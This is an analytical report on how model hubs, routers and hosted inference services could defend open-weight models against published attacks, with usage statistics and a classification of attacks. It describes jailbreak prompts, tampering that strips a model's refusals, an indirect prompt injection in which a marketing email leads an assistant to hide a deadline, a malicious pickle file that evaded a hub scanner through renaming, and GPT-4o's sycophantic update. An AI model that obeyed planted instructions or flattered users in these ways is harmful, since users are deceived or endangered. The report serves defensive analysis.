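# Model hubs and hosted inference services as points of defence for open-weight AI models

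## How open-weight models reach their users, and who can step in

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the numerical parameters produced by training) are available for anyone to download and run on suitable hardware. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer controls or contracts for. Users send it text and get text back, but never have a copy of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, including fully closed, hosted access, access over an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), downloadable and fully open. Open-weight models belong to the downloadable level. They often come without their training data, and according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*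 (2025), such models first overtook strictly open-source models in 2025.

Researchers regularly publish attacks on AI models, such as prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse, ways of retraining it until it stops refusing, and hidden triggers that make it misbehave. Once an attack is published, the developer of an open-weight model can do little about the copies already on other people's machines, because those copies are updated only if their owners download the update. But models also pass through intermediaries on their way to users. Model hubs are sites that store and distribute model files uploaded by other people. Inference providers run models on their own machines and sell access to them ("inference" means running a trained model). What each can do about an attack depends on its position between the developer and the user.

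### From the developer's upload to a runnable copy

OpenAI put gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face, the main hub for open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts its downloads there at over 3 million a month. On the hub, the model is a repository, a folder of files with a version history, under OpenAI's account. OpenAI can replace the files, and Hugging Face, which stores them, can block access to them. Nobody sees any prompts at this point because the model isn't running yet.

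Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, treat hubs as a new kind of platform for user-generated content, different because the content is also a tool. Their cases include Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub for image-generation models. They called Hugging Face, which hosted some 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. By September 2026 it had over 3 million, according to Nvidia figures reported in Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*.

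The chipmaker Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, a chokepoint in the distribution of open-weight models. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia promises to keep the platform open. However, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) notes that Hugging Face reportedly turned down an earlier $500 million offer from Nvidia so that no single investor could sway its decisions.

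Many users only run modified versions of the developer's files. These may be derivatives, made by changing or adding to a model's weights, or quantised copies, which store the same weights at lower numerical precision. People usually quantise a model to save memory. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, it takes up about a quarter of the space. Developers mostly leave it to others to make their models run on small machines. Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 code contributions to llama.cpp, the open-source program that underlies much of the software for running language models at home. Across the 69 model families with at least five contributions each, the median number from the model's own developer was zero.

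The quantised copies often come from third parties too. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* gives the example of QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team. A quantised version uploaded by a user named bartowski had 126,981 downloads, while Qwen's own quantised version had 81,572. The two are in separate repositories under separate accounts, so if Qwen corrected the original model, bartowski's copy would stay the same until bartowski made a new one.

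Uncensored models are derivatives built to undo the developer's safety work, so they no longer refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) to disable the models' safeguards.

Even a user who loads the developer's own repository may not get its latest version. Hugging Face's *huggingface hub docs markdown sections* explains how to request an exact version by its commit hash, a code that identifies a single state of the files. Software pinned to a version this way keeps loading it even after the developer releases a new one. People have good reasons to pin versions, mainly to keep a working system from changing unexpectedly.

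### Who runs the model, and who sees the prompts

Whichever copy the user picks, some machine has to run it.

| Arrangement | Who holds the running copy | Who handles the prompts | Who can change what runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference provider | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Provider behind a router | The provider | The router, then the provider | The provider; the router can pick another one |
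| Space (a demo app on Hugging Face) | Hugging Face's machine, under the creator's account | The creator's code, on Hugging Face's machine | The creator; Hugging Face can block it |
| Self-hosting | The user, on owned or rented hardware | The user | The user |
| Closed model, for comparison | The vendor or its cloud partner | The vendor or its cloud partner | The vendor |

A router is a service that passes each request on to one of many inference providers. Hugging Face runs one, called *Inference Providers*, alongside its hub. It lists 18 providers, including Hugging Face's own. By default, the router sends a request for gpt-oss-120b to the fastest provider, and the request can go to another if that provider becomes unavailable. Users can instead ask for the cheapest provider, or choose a specific one by adding its name to the model's name. A user who types only "gpt-oss-120b" may therefore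 not know which provider runs the model. Users who dislike one provider's filter can also switch providers by changing one word in the request.

A router can inspect traffic without storing it, which is all that a simple filter needs. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* states that the company does not store requests or responses that pass through its router, and refers users to each provider's policy for how that provider handles them. OpenRouter, a competing router, does not store prompts by default either, with exceptions that include abuse prevention on some endpoints. Yet it says it will screen requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, including requests from customers who have chosen zero retention. The providers behind the router have their own logging and retention policies, which OpenRouter lists separately, and some keep prompts and responses solely to prevent abuse.

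Hosts can normally read what they process, but one service running gpt-oss-120b is an exception. The search company DuckDuckGo offers the model in its chat service, Duck.ai, through a provider called Tinfoil. Tinfoil runs it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot look into. DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?* states that Tinfoil can see neither the prompts nor the answers. To check uploaded images and files for child abuse material, DuckDuckGo has to send them outside the encrypted channel to an external moderation company. Text prompts do not get that check. This arrangement protects users' privacy but makes it harder to rely on the host for filtering.

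According to Hugging Face's *Spaces*, a Space is a demo app that sits on its creator's profile and that visitors use in the browser. *Spaces Overview* adds that the creator sets it up as a repository and chooses who can see it. The creator therefore decides which model runs and what happens to the text that visitors type. Hugging Face can supply the hardware, which limits the size of the model. The larger of the two options in *Spaces ZeroGPU* has 96 GB of memory.

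The remaining route is self-hosting, where no intermediary sees a prompt or can swap the files. The hub can intervene only until the model is downloaded. Lee and colleagues argue that llama.cpp moved computation onto users' own devices but left Hugging Face in charge of much that comes before, including where people find models, which scripts convert the files, and which site the software loads from by default. In February 2026 the program's core team became Hugging Face employees. This gives Hugging Face influence over defaults but nothing close to a veto, since llama.cpp keeps its open-source licence and anyone may copy and change it. That influence is still useful to a defender, because most people who just want a working model have no reason to change the defaults.

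### The closed model's advantage

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Users did not have to do anything, because they could only use the copy that OpenAI served. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which nobody could have recalled in the same way.

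They point to two further differences. A closed vendor can add filters that users cannot remove, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without filters. A closed vendor can also monitor use, check who its customers are and enforce its policies. Vendors evidently value these abilities. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days from business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI is testing a system meant to detect patterns of misuse across related interactions without retaining the data.

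Closed models are also vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and a vendor with a single copy to patch still needs a patch that works. Once it has one, it can protect every user by updating that copy.

An inference provider has most of the same powers over its own copy of an open-weight model. It can replace the model files, add a filter or close an account. But it doesn't control the model exclusively, because other providers offer the same weights, and anyone with the hardware to run them can download them from the hub.

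### Why a fix that spreads changes the case for publishing attacks

Publishing an attack informs both attackers and defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) identify what determines which side gains more. Each side's gain depends on whether it would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether it can use that knowledge. Defenders gain more when publication draws more people into working on a solution, when an effective solution exists, and when that solution is easy to spread. Ease of spreading depends on whether someone can impose the solution centrally and, if not, how readily individuals will adopt it.

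Some flaws are much harder to fix than others once they are disclosed. When a researcher discloses a flaw in a website, the owner changes the code and the fix takes effect at once. Downloaded software often updates itself over the internet. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key in the same system. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, building by building, all over the world.

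When an open-weight model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can fix it for all its users at once. People who host their own copies must each install the fix themselves. The corrected file may be free to download, but an owner who wants the harmful output will not bother. Publishing an attack can therefore help defenders where models are hosted by a provider and help attackers where they are self-hosted. The overall balance depends partly on how many people are in each group, which needs to be measured.

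The analogy has limits. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication favours attackers more often in AI than in computer security, mainly because much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies their framework to model release and tentatively reaches a similar conclusion. Hubs and providers cannot change social habits; they affect one factor in the framework, the difficulty of spreading a solution, and only where a solution exists.

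An intermediary can spread a defence in three ways. A provider or router can filter prompts or outputs by running a guard model (a separate classifier) over them and blocking those that match the attack. A hub can remove a dangerous model or restrict who may download it, so that new users no longer find it there. A hub can also replace the vulnerable version with a corrected one, which a provider can then start serving. Each measure leaves a gap, because other providers may not filter, copies downloaded before a removal still work, and systems pinned to an older version don't receive the correction.

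### Available to all, accessible to fewer

Measures at model hubs and hosted inference services are worth taking because not everyone can run every model at home. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains why by distinguishing availability from accessibility. A model is available when its developer has released it, and accessible when people can actually use it. Accessibility requires resources (hardware and money), technical usability (such as an interface) and utility (such as support for the user's language).

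Almost no one can afford the hardware to run the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 GPUs even at the reduced precision of 8 bits per weight, and twelve at its original precision and full context length. Solaiman and colleagues put the GPUs at about $25,000 each, so eight cost about $200,000, not counting the server. They put the minimum hardware cost for DeepSeek v3 at $256,000. In early 2025 the same model cost $1.10 per million tokens of output over an API (a token is a word or a piece of one), so $256,000 would have bought about 230 billion tokens. Renting GPUs by the hour lowers the entry price, but users still have to set up the model. When Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, asked her audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one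 in Python, far fewer hands went up for the second.

Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, also points out that cost and difficulty keep out both researchers and malicious users. A host or hub can therefore limit the use of a model to some extent without removing it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Gorwa and Veale recount that Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment, which would have made it less accessible. The staff eventually blocked it altogether.

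It is hard to say how long hardware limits will keep users dependent on hosts, because two trends have opposite effects. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which uses download records from June 2020 to August 2025, finds a 17-fold increase in average model size, which pushes users towards companies with large machines. It also finds a fivefold growth in quantisation, which lets models run on smaller machines. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters fits in the ordinary memory of a home computer, and small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained to imitate it) can also run on one. If an attack works on models of that size, many of its users will be able to run them on their own computers, where no provider can step in.

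## Measuring how much use passes through hubs and hosted services

A filter at an inference provider only affects prompts sent to that provider, so what such filters could achieve depends on the hosted share of open-weight use. This share is H / (H + S), where H is the amount of hosted use and S is the amount of self-hosted use. A hub's reach is a different quantity, because a hub can only affect copies that users have not yet downloaded from it.

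The available counts capture neither H nor S in full. Researchers mostly use counts of Hugging Face downloads, derivatives uploaded there, and tokens passing through routers.

### What a download counts

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. By then, models from Chinese developers had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for US models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. About 75% of all downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a third were of models with 7 to 9 billion.

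Lambert and Brand give two download totals for the same period. One is 2.04 billion, the sum of the Chinese, US and European figures. The other is "over 3 billion", for all the models they tracked. They don't explain the gap. Some of it may come from developers missing from their list of regions, such as EleutherAI, whose small model pythia-160m had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026. Some may come from their removal of suspicious spikes in the older data. The lower total suits the regional comparison better because it uses the same figures.

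Lambert and Brand count any web request to the server that holds a model's files as a download, so downloads correspond only loosely to installations. A download could be a person fetching a model to a laptop, a company copying it to a data centre to serve a million customers, or a test program fetching it again every time a programmer changes a line of code.

Downloads can far exceed installations. DeepSeek-V3 had 16.5 million downloads by May 2026, and the hardware to run it costs at least $256,000 on the estimate given earlier. If every download were a separate installation, the machines would have cost about $4.2 trillion. That is eight times the estimated $520 billion of capital expenditure on AI infrastructure for 2025 cited in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). The great majority of downloads must therefore be repeats, tests or machines fetching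 the files again.

Download counts can also greatly understate use. *Thomson* (2026) describes an organisation that built its own system for running models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2. Since April 2026 the system had served more than 40 million requests and processed 370 billion tokens. Hugging Face may have recorded all of the organisation's GLM-5.2 use as a handful of downloads. The organisation had a good reason to host GLM-5.2 itself, because doing so cost 19.7% less than buying from inference providers.

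Researchers with better data can correct for repeat downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's internal logs to count at most one download per user per day, and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. It counts 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, across 851,000 models of every kind, including image and speech models. That is hardly more than Lambert and Brand count for just the language models they cover, although their period extends seven months later, when downloads were growing fast.

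Even after this clean-up, old models looked implausibly popular. One cause is vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code. Many of the results therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old. This makes sense for tracking popularity, but it is risky for a defender because it also leaves out real systems that still run an old version and that a corrected release might not reach.

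Lambert and Brand report a sixfold increase in a year, from 339 million downloads in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, because they removed spikes only from the data up to July 2025 and added unfiltered counts from August onwards.

Finally, Lambert and Brand acknowledge that their totals leave out meaningful traffic through hubs other than Hugging Face, such as ModelScope. Because ModelScope is a Chinese hub, the totals probably understate downloads of Chinese models most. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, fetches them by default from its own library, so those downloads are missing too.

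### Derivatives and repackaged copies

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of the model it came from. Lambert and Brand used these tags to count the derivatives of each model they tracked. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

This count helps defenders see where a flaw may have spread. If an attack exploits something a Qwen model learned in its original training, many of the models built on it may have inherited the weakness. But the count is a poor measure of use. A derivative needs only six downloads to qualify, and Lambert and Brand attribute an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past this threshold. The count also omits models whose uploaders leave out the tag, and the makers of uncensored models may not always want to say where their models came from.

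Lambert and Brand also exclude repackaged copies in GGUF and MLX, two file formats that people use mainly to run models on their own computers. Lambert and Brand wanted to count only new models. But these copies matter a lot to a defender because many self-hosting users run them.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* found that three groups that specialise in repackaging other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. A hub that wanted to warn the users of a flawed model would have to reach those who downloaded repackaged copies, since more people may be getting the model from repackagers than from its developer.

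### What a router's tokens count

Routers record something closer to actual use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter's logs of billions of requests, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Several of the researchers work at OpenRouter, and the others are at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. For each request, the logs show the time, the model, the provider and the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer. The researchers had no access to the text, although OpenRouter sorts a small sample of prompts by topic.

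Open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. For much of the first half of that year, two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, together accounted for more than half of open-model tokens. By the end of the study period, no single open model consistently held more than 20 to 25%, so a fix to any one model would have reached at most about a quarter of open-model traffic.

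The one-third figure compares open models with closed ones on a single router, where all use is hosted by definition. It doesn't measure how much open-weight use is hosted and how much is self-hosted.

The open share has also swung widely, and researchers disagree about its level even for the same year:

| Source | Period | Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* | First week of January 2024 | 84.4% |
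| Nagle and Yue | Monthly average in their 2025 paper | About 20% |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2025 | Consistently below 30% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Late 2025 | About a third |
| Tunguz | Undated, after 2025 began | 69.1% |

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper, uses OpenRouter's records. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses figures collected from OpenRouter's public pages and finds that the open share fell after August 2025. The highest recent figure comes from the blog of Tunguz, a venture capital investor, and covers only tokens from models he could identify as open or closed. It is weaker evidence than the academic studies, but the direction is believable. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that open and other models gained a lot of ground on OpenRouter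 after R1 came out in January 2025. The market was booming, and closed models from the four top US laboratories also grew over the same period, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week.

A share that moves this much in under three years probably reflects who uses OpenRouter as much as any general preference for open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* considered using OpenRouter's figures but rejected them on the grounds that they cover a limited selection of users and models and lean towards models that have no API elsewhere.

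Tokens are also an awkward unit for judging a safety measure. The average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, mainly because of programming, where a request often contains more than 20,000 tokens of code. One such request counts as much as a hundred questions of 200 tokens each. A request for help with something dangerous can be very short, so a provider with a small share of the tokens might still receive a large share of the harmful requests. Counting requests or users would be more informative, but nearly all published shares are measured in tokens.

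### Small models on the hub, large ones on the router

How important a model looks depends heavily on whether use is measured in downloads or tokens. The table below compares Lambert and Brand's download figures with Aubakirova and colleagues' token counts.

| Developer | Hugging Face downloads | OpenRouter tokens, Nov 2024 to Nov 2025 | Tokens per download |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 128 million (to January 2026) | 14.37 trillion | 112,000 |
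| Mistral | 124 million (to January 2026) | 2.92 trillion | 23,000 |
| Meta (Llama) | 476 million (to March 2026) | 3.96 trillion | 8,300 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 942 million (to March 2026) | 5.59 trillion | 5,900 |

The last column is only a rough measure, since the periods differ and the router's tokens come from relatively few copies on providers' machines. Still, DeepSeek's figure is about 19 times Qwen's, mainly because of model size. Qwen publishes many small models and leads downloads of models under 10 billion parameters, with a 44% share. DeepSeek is known for very large models, which most people can only use through a provider, and has 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters.

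Individual models can barely appear in one of the two counts. Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and by January 2026 had 27.2% of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's monthly top ten, without a comparable number of downloads. Meta's share of those tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning that none of its models were still in the top ten, yet Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives on Hugging Face.

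Lambert and Brand argue that the usage data they have seen correlate strongly with downloads. That seems right for the broad trend they care about most, the shift from US to Chinese models. But a defender usually has to deal with an attack on a particular model, and for a single model one count can be high while the other is low.

The typical download is even smaller when models other than chatbots are included. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that the median downloaded model had 406 million parameters in 2025, up from 326 million in 2023. The mean in 2025 was 20.8 billion because a few very large models raised it. Many of the small models classify text or images and have no refusals to remove, so the median doesn't show the size of a typical chatbot. It does suggest that most people's hardware has improved far more slowly than the largest models have grown.

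On OpenRouter, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share during the year to November 2025. Mozilla.ai argues in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that this is a poor measure of their real popularity. Developers design such models to run on ordinary computers, through programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, and OpenRouter does not record that use. Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest in this argument, because it goes on to promote its own product for tracking local use. But Aubakirova and colleagues also say that total use of small models may well have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell.

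Neither side estimates the missing use, but *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models locally, shows why some of them do so on a large scale. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest provider. This leaves out the price of the computer, but the saving is considerable for someone who already owns a good graphics card. Other members found that hosted services handled heavy workloads better.

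### How many hosts would have to act

A defender also needs to know how hosted traffic divides among providers. If 20 companies serve the same model and one handles 80% of the requests, that company's filter alone covers most of the traffic. It would cover only 5% if the requests were split equally.

The number of providers is fairly well documented, and it is rising. Demirer and colleagues count 27 inference providers on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by late 2025, most of them serving mainly open models. Some of these models had more than 20 providers each. Similarly, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of the 29 providers listed on AI Ping, a router run by the Chinese company QingCheng.AI, served DeepSeek-V3 or R1 in the last quarter of 2025.

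It is much harder to find out how much use passes through each host. Li and colleagues report that the five most popular of 16 groups of models received 87.4% of requests, but those shares are broken down by model group, not by hosting company. They also warn that a model offered by many hosts isn't necessarily used heavily. Few customers called QwQ-32B, for example, though a fair number of providers offered it.

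Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and 20 equal companies score 500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the index for the whole language model inference market fell by 54% in three years, from 4,558 in early 2023. That figure covers both closed and open models, and much of the fall comes from OpenAI's share dropping from 65% to 34%. It can't show how many hosts a popular open model depends on.

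How much concentration helps also depends on what users want. If most of a model's customers buy from three large providers and want protection, persuading those three to provide it can protect most customers. But someone looking for a harmful answer can try another provider, so small hosts matter as much as large ones for preventing misuse.

Li and colleagues also found that customers kept calling older models, such as Qwen2.5-72B, after newer ones had come out. A provider that wants to protect its customers therefore has to examine its older models too, even though researchers may pay them little attention.

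### The missing denominator

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market in language model inference. Multiplying its open-model tokens by a hundred would not give a reliable total for hosted open-weight use, because much of the rest of the market consists of closed models that companies such as OpenAI sell directly. The open share there could be far lower than on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's logs also don't include use of open models that customers buy directly from a cloud company such as Microsoft or a specialist such as Together AI.

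Even the size of the market is uncertain. Nagle and Yue estimate it at $35.1 billion, $42.7 billion or $60.4 billion for 2025, depending on the method. Spending is also hard to convert into use because open models are so cheap. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* puts them at only about 15% of spending on OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue also leave out subscription chatbots and fine-tuned models, some of which run on open weights.

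Those difficulties all concern H, the hosted part. S, the self-hosted part, has no central record. Nagle and Yue call complete measurement of open-model use "nearly impossible" because so much of it may happen locally. Researchers can find some servers that their owners have left exposed to the internet, but a model running on a laptop or inside a company network leaves no public trace.

The hosted share depends heavily on the size of S. If hosted services process 10 trillion tokens of open-weight use a week and self-hosting users process another 1 trillion, the hosted share is 91%. If self-hosting users process 30 trillion, it is 25%. The download and router data don't rule out either case. Nobody knows how many in-house systems like the one in *Thomson* exist. That system processed 370 billion tokens in a matter of months, and 39 like it would equal everything that DeepSeek's models processed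 on OpenRouter in the 13 months to November 2025.

There is therefore no sound overall figure for the share of open-weight use that passes through hosted services. Neither OpenRouter's open share nor the number of downloads measures it.

A defender can estimate the hosted share somewhat better for a particular model, because its size is a clue to where it runs. The share is probably high for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, although large organisations may run it themselves. It is probably much lower for a model with 7 billion, regardless of the router's figures. Providers could reduce the uncertainty further by publishing how many requests they serve for each open model. Hugging Face could regularly publish how many distinct users download each one, which it can already count from its internal logs.

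Even an accurate average for the share of use that passes through hosted services would probably overstate their value as a point of defence, because people who run models at home are not a random sample of users. Some want privacy or lower costs. Members of the forum in *Open AI in the Wild* also complained about "paternalistic" safety filters and welcomed open-weight models as a way to set their own rules. Most of them presumably have harmless reasons, but people with harmful ones have an even stronger motive to avoid a host that can read their prompts. The hosted share of misuse is therefore likely to be lower than the hosted share of use.

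## Sorting a published attack by what can stop it

When a hub or an inference provider learns of a new attack, it needs to settle two questions. The first is whether the person running the model wants protection. Some published attacks serve someone seeking harmful output, but in others the person running the model is the victim and would welcome a host's help. The second is what the attack acts on, which may be prompts, weights, model files or serving software (the program that loads a model and answers requests with it).

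The first question matters most because whether a defence stays in place depends on the answer. In an attack on the user, the victim will accept a filter or install an update, and has no reason to look for a host without them. In a misuse attack, the person running or prompting the model wants the harmful result, and can keep the old weights or move to another host.

Who can see an attack depends on what it acts on. Providers and routers handle prompts, and hubs handle weights and model files. Flaws in serving software are mainly for its maintainers to address, since they write the fix that hosts and self-hosting users install.

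Sometimes the person typing and the organisation running the model want different things. Suppose a shop fine-tunes an open-weight model to use as a customer-service chatbot, and a visitor tries to trick it into writing something vile. The shop wants to prevent this and will gladly buy from a provider that filters, and the visitor has no say in that choice. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, with an attacker who prepares prompts on the public model and then tries them on a company's private version. A filter can protect the company even though the attacker may still get the same text by running the public model at home.

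### A jailbreak prompt

A jailbreak prompt gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. It is normally a misuse attack. The provider can check the prompt and the answer with a guard model, though these models miss some attacks and block some harmless requests.

People who run a model themselves avoid a host's filter, but they rarely need a jailbreak prompt because they can download uncensored models. Publishing a new jailbreak for an open-weight model therefore adds most to what people can do on hosted services, where a host's filter can block it. This makes jailbreak prompts a better target for hosts than the ease of self-hosting would suggest. Filtering matters even more for a very large model that only a few organisations can run and that nobody has yet stripped of its refusals, because a jailbreak may be the only practical way to get harmful answers from it.

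### A change to the weights that removes refusals

Someone who downloads a model can alter its weights so that it stops refusing requests, and no intermediary sees this happen. A hub sees the altered model only if that person uploads it, and a provider sees it only if a customer asks to have it served. The hub can then remove the model and the provider can decline to run it, but copies already downloaded keep working, and anyone with the original weights can make the change again.

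This leaves safeguards inside the model itself, which would have to survive modification. Casper and colleagues review attempts to build such safeguards. Fine-tuning for harmful behaviour consistently undoes ordinary safety training within dozens of steps. Developers of more resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers test these methods, the best last only several hundred steps. Even several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so it is unclear whether this kind of resistance can ever be a serious barrier.

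Newer tests support this. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences added. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the average above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%.

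A safeguard can also resist one kind of change but fail against another. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether two safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning could withstand an edit that needs no training. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model protected by the safeguard SEAM, the edit raised the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 1% to 93%, close to the unprotected model's 97%. The other safeguard, TAR, did better, but harmful answers still rose from 5% to 26% on one benchmark and from 4% to 62% on another. These figures somewhat favour the attack, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked.

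Casper and colleagues see more promise in leaving dangerous material out of the training data, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. Some models trained this way have much less knowledge of biological threats and resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The method seems to work for whole scientific fields, but much less well for simple tendencies such as refusing or being offensive. But one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant scientific paper. Nobody yet knows how well filtering works where harmful and useful knowledge overlap heavily, as in computer security.

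Casper and colleagues also looked at what developers disclose about ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. None of the developers mentioned training their models to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing for resistance. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it, but a hub or provider can't assume that they did.

Some people remove refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company that trains a model on its own documents might lose those safeguards without noticing. The company wants protection, so a hub that detects the problem should warn it, and a provider can offer it a filter. The owner will cooperate, even though the damage to the weights may look much the same as in a deliberately uncensored model.

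### Hidden instructions in a document

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read email or edit code. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the user's conversation with the agent. The user is the victim and may never find out about the attack.

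Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would usually find it harder, because the contestants could see the conversation before writing their instructions and knew exactly which action to aim for.

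The provider sees the hidden instructions, because the agent sends the document to the model as part of the prompt. But it can't simply reuse its jailbreak filter. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that safety classifiers built for chat work poorly on instructions planted in an agent's surroundings. That makes sense, because an instruction to mark an email as read is harmless in most conversations. The most effective single defence was to strengthen the agent's own instructions, though this made some models less useful. Whoever builds the agent usually controls those instructions.

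Filters and stronger instructions will miss some of these attacks, and self-hosted agents have no provider to filter for them. But nearly everyone who runs an agent would want protection from them, so a guard model turned on by default in popular self-hosting software could protect many users without a provider.

### A malicious model file

Some file formats, such as pickle, a common way to save data in Python, can carry program code as well as weights. An attacker can upload a model file with hostile code that runs when somebody loads it. The victim may be a hobbyist or an inference provider.

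The hub is in the best position to respond here because it holds the file before anyone downloads it. It can scan the file, warn users and take it down. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), Hugging Face's scanner for pickle files relies on lists of permitted and forbidden operations, which are bound to be incomplete. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the scanner by uploading the same malicious pickle file under several names. The scanner flagged the file when the name ended in .pt or .pkl, but reported that it was not a pickle when the name ended in .json or .keras.

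Hugging Face reduces the problem by running several companies' scanners and showing the most severe verdict. It also adds detection for new threats as they become known. After the same researchers published one of their flaws, Hugging Face announced new definitions from the security company Protect AI and cited the flaw as an example of what they could detect. Publication helped defenders here because one company could extend the defence to everyone who downloads from its hub. Anyone who had already downloaded such a file, or got it elsewhere, would still need an update to the software that loads it.

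| Attack | Who wants it stopped | Intermediary that sees it | Main measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | Seldom the person typing; often a business whose chatbot it is | Provider, and any router | Filter prompts and outputs | Other hosts, self-hosting, attacks the filter misses |
| Weights changed to remove refusals | Only owners who did it by accident | Hub, if someone uploads the model; provider, if a customer wants it served | Remove the model or decline to serve it | Earlier downloads and changes made in private |
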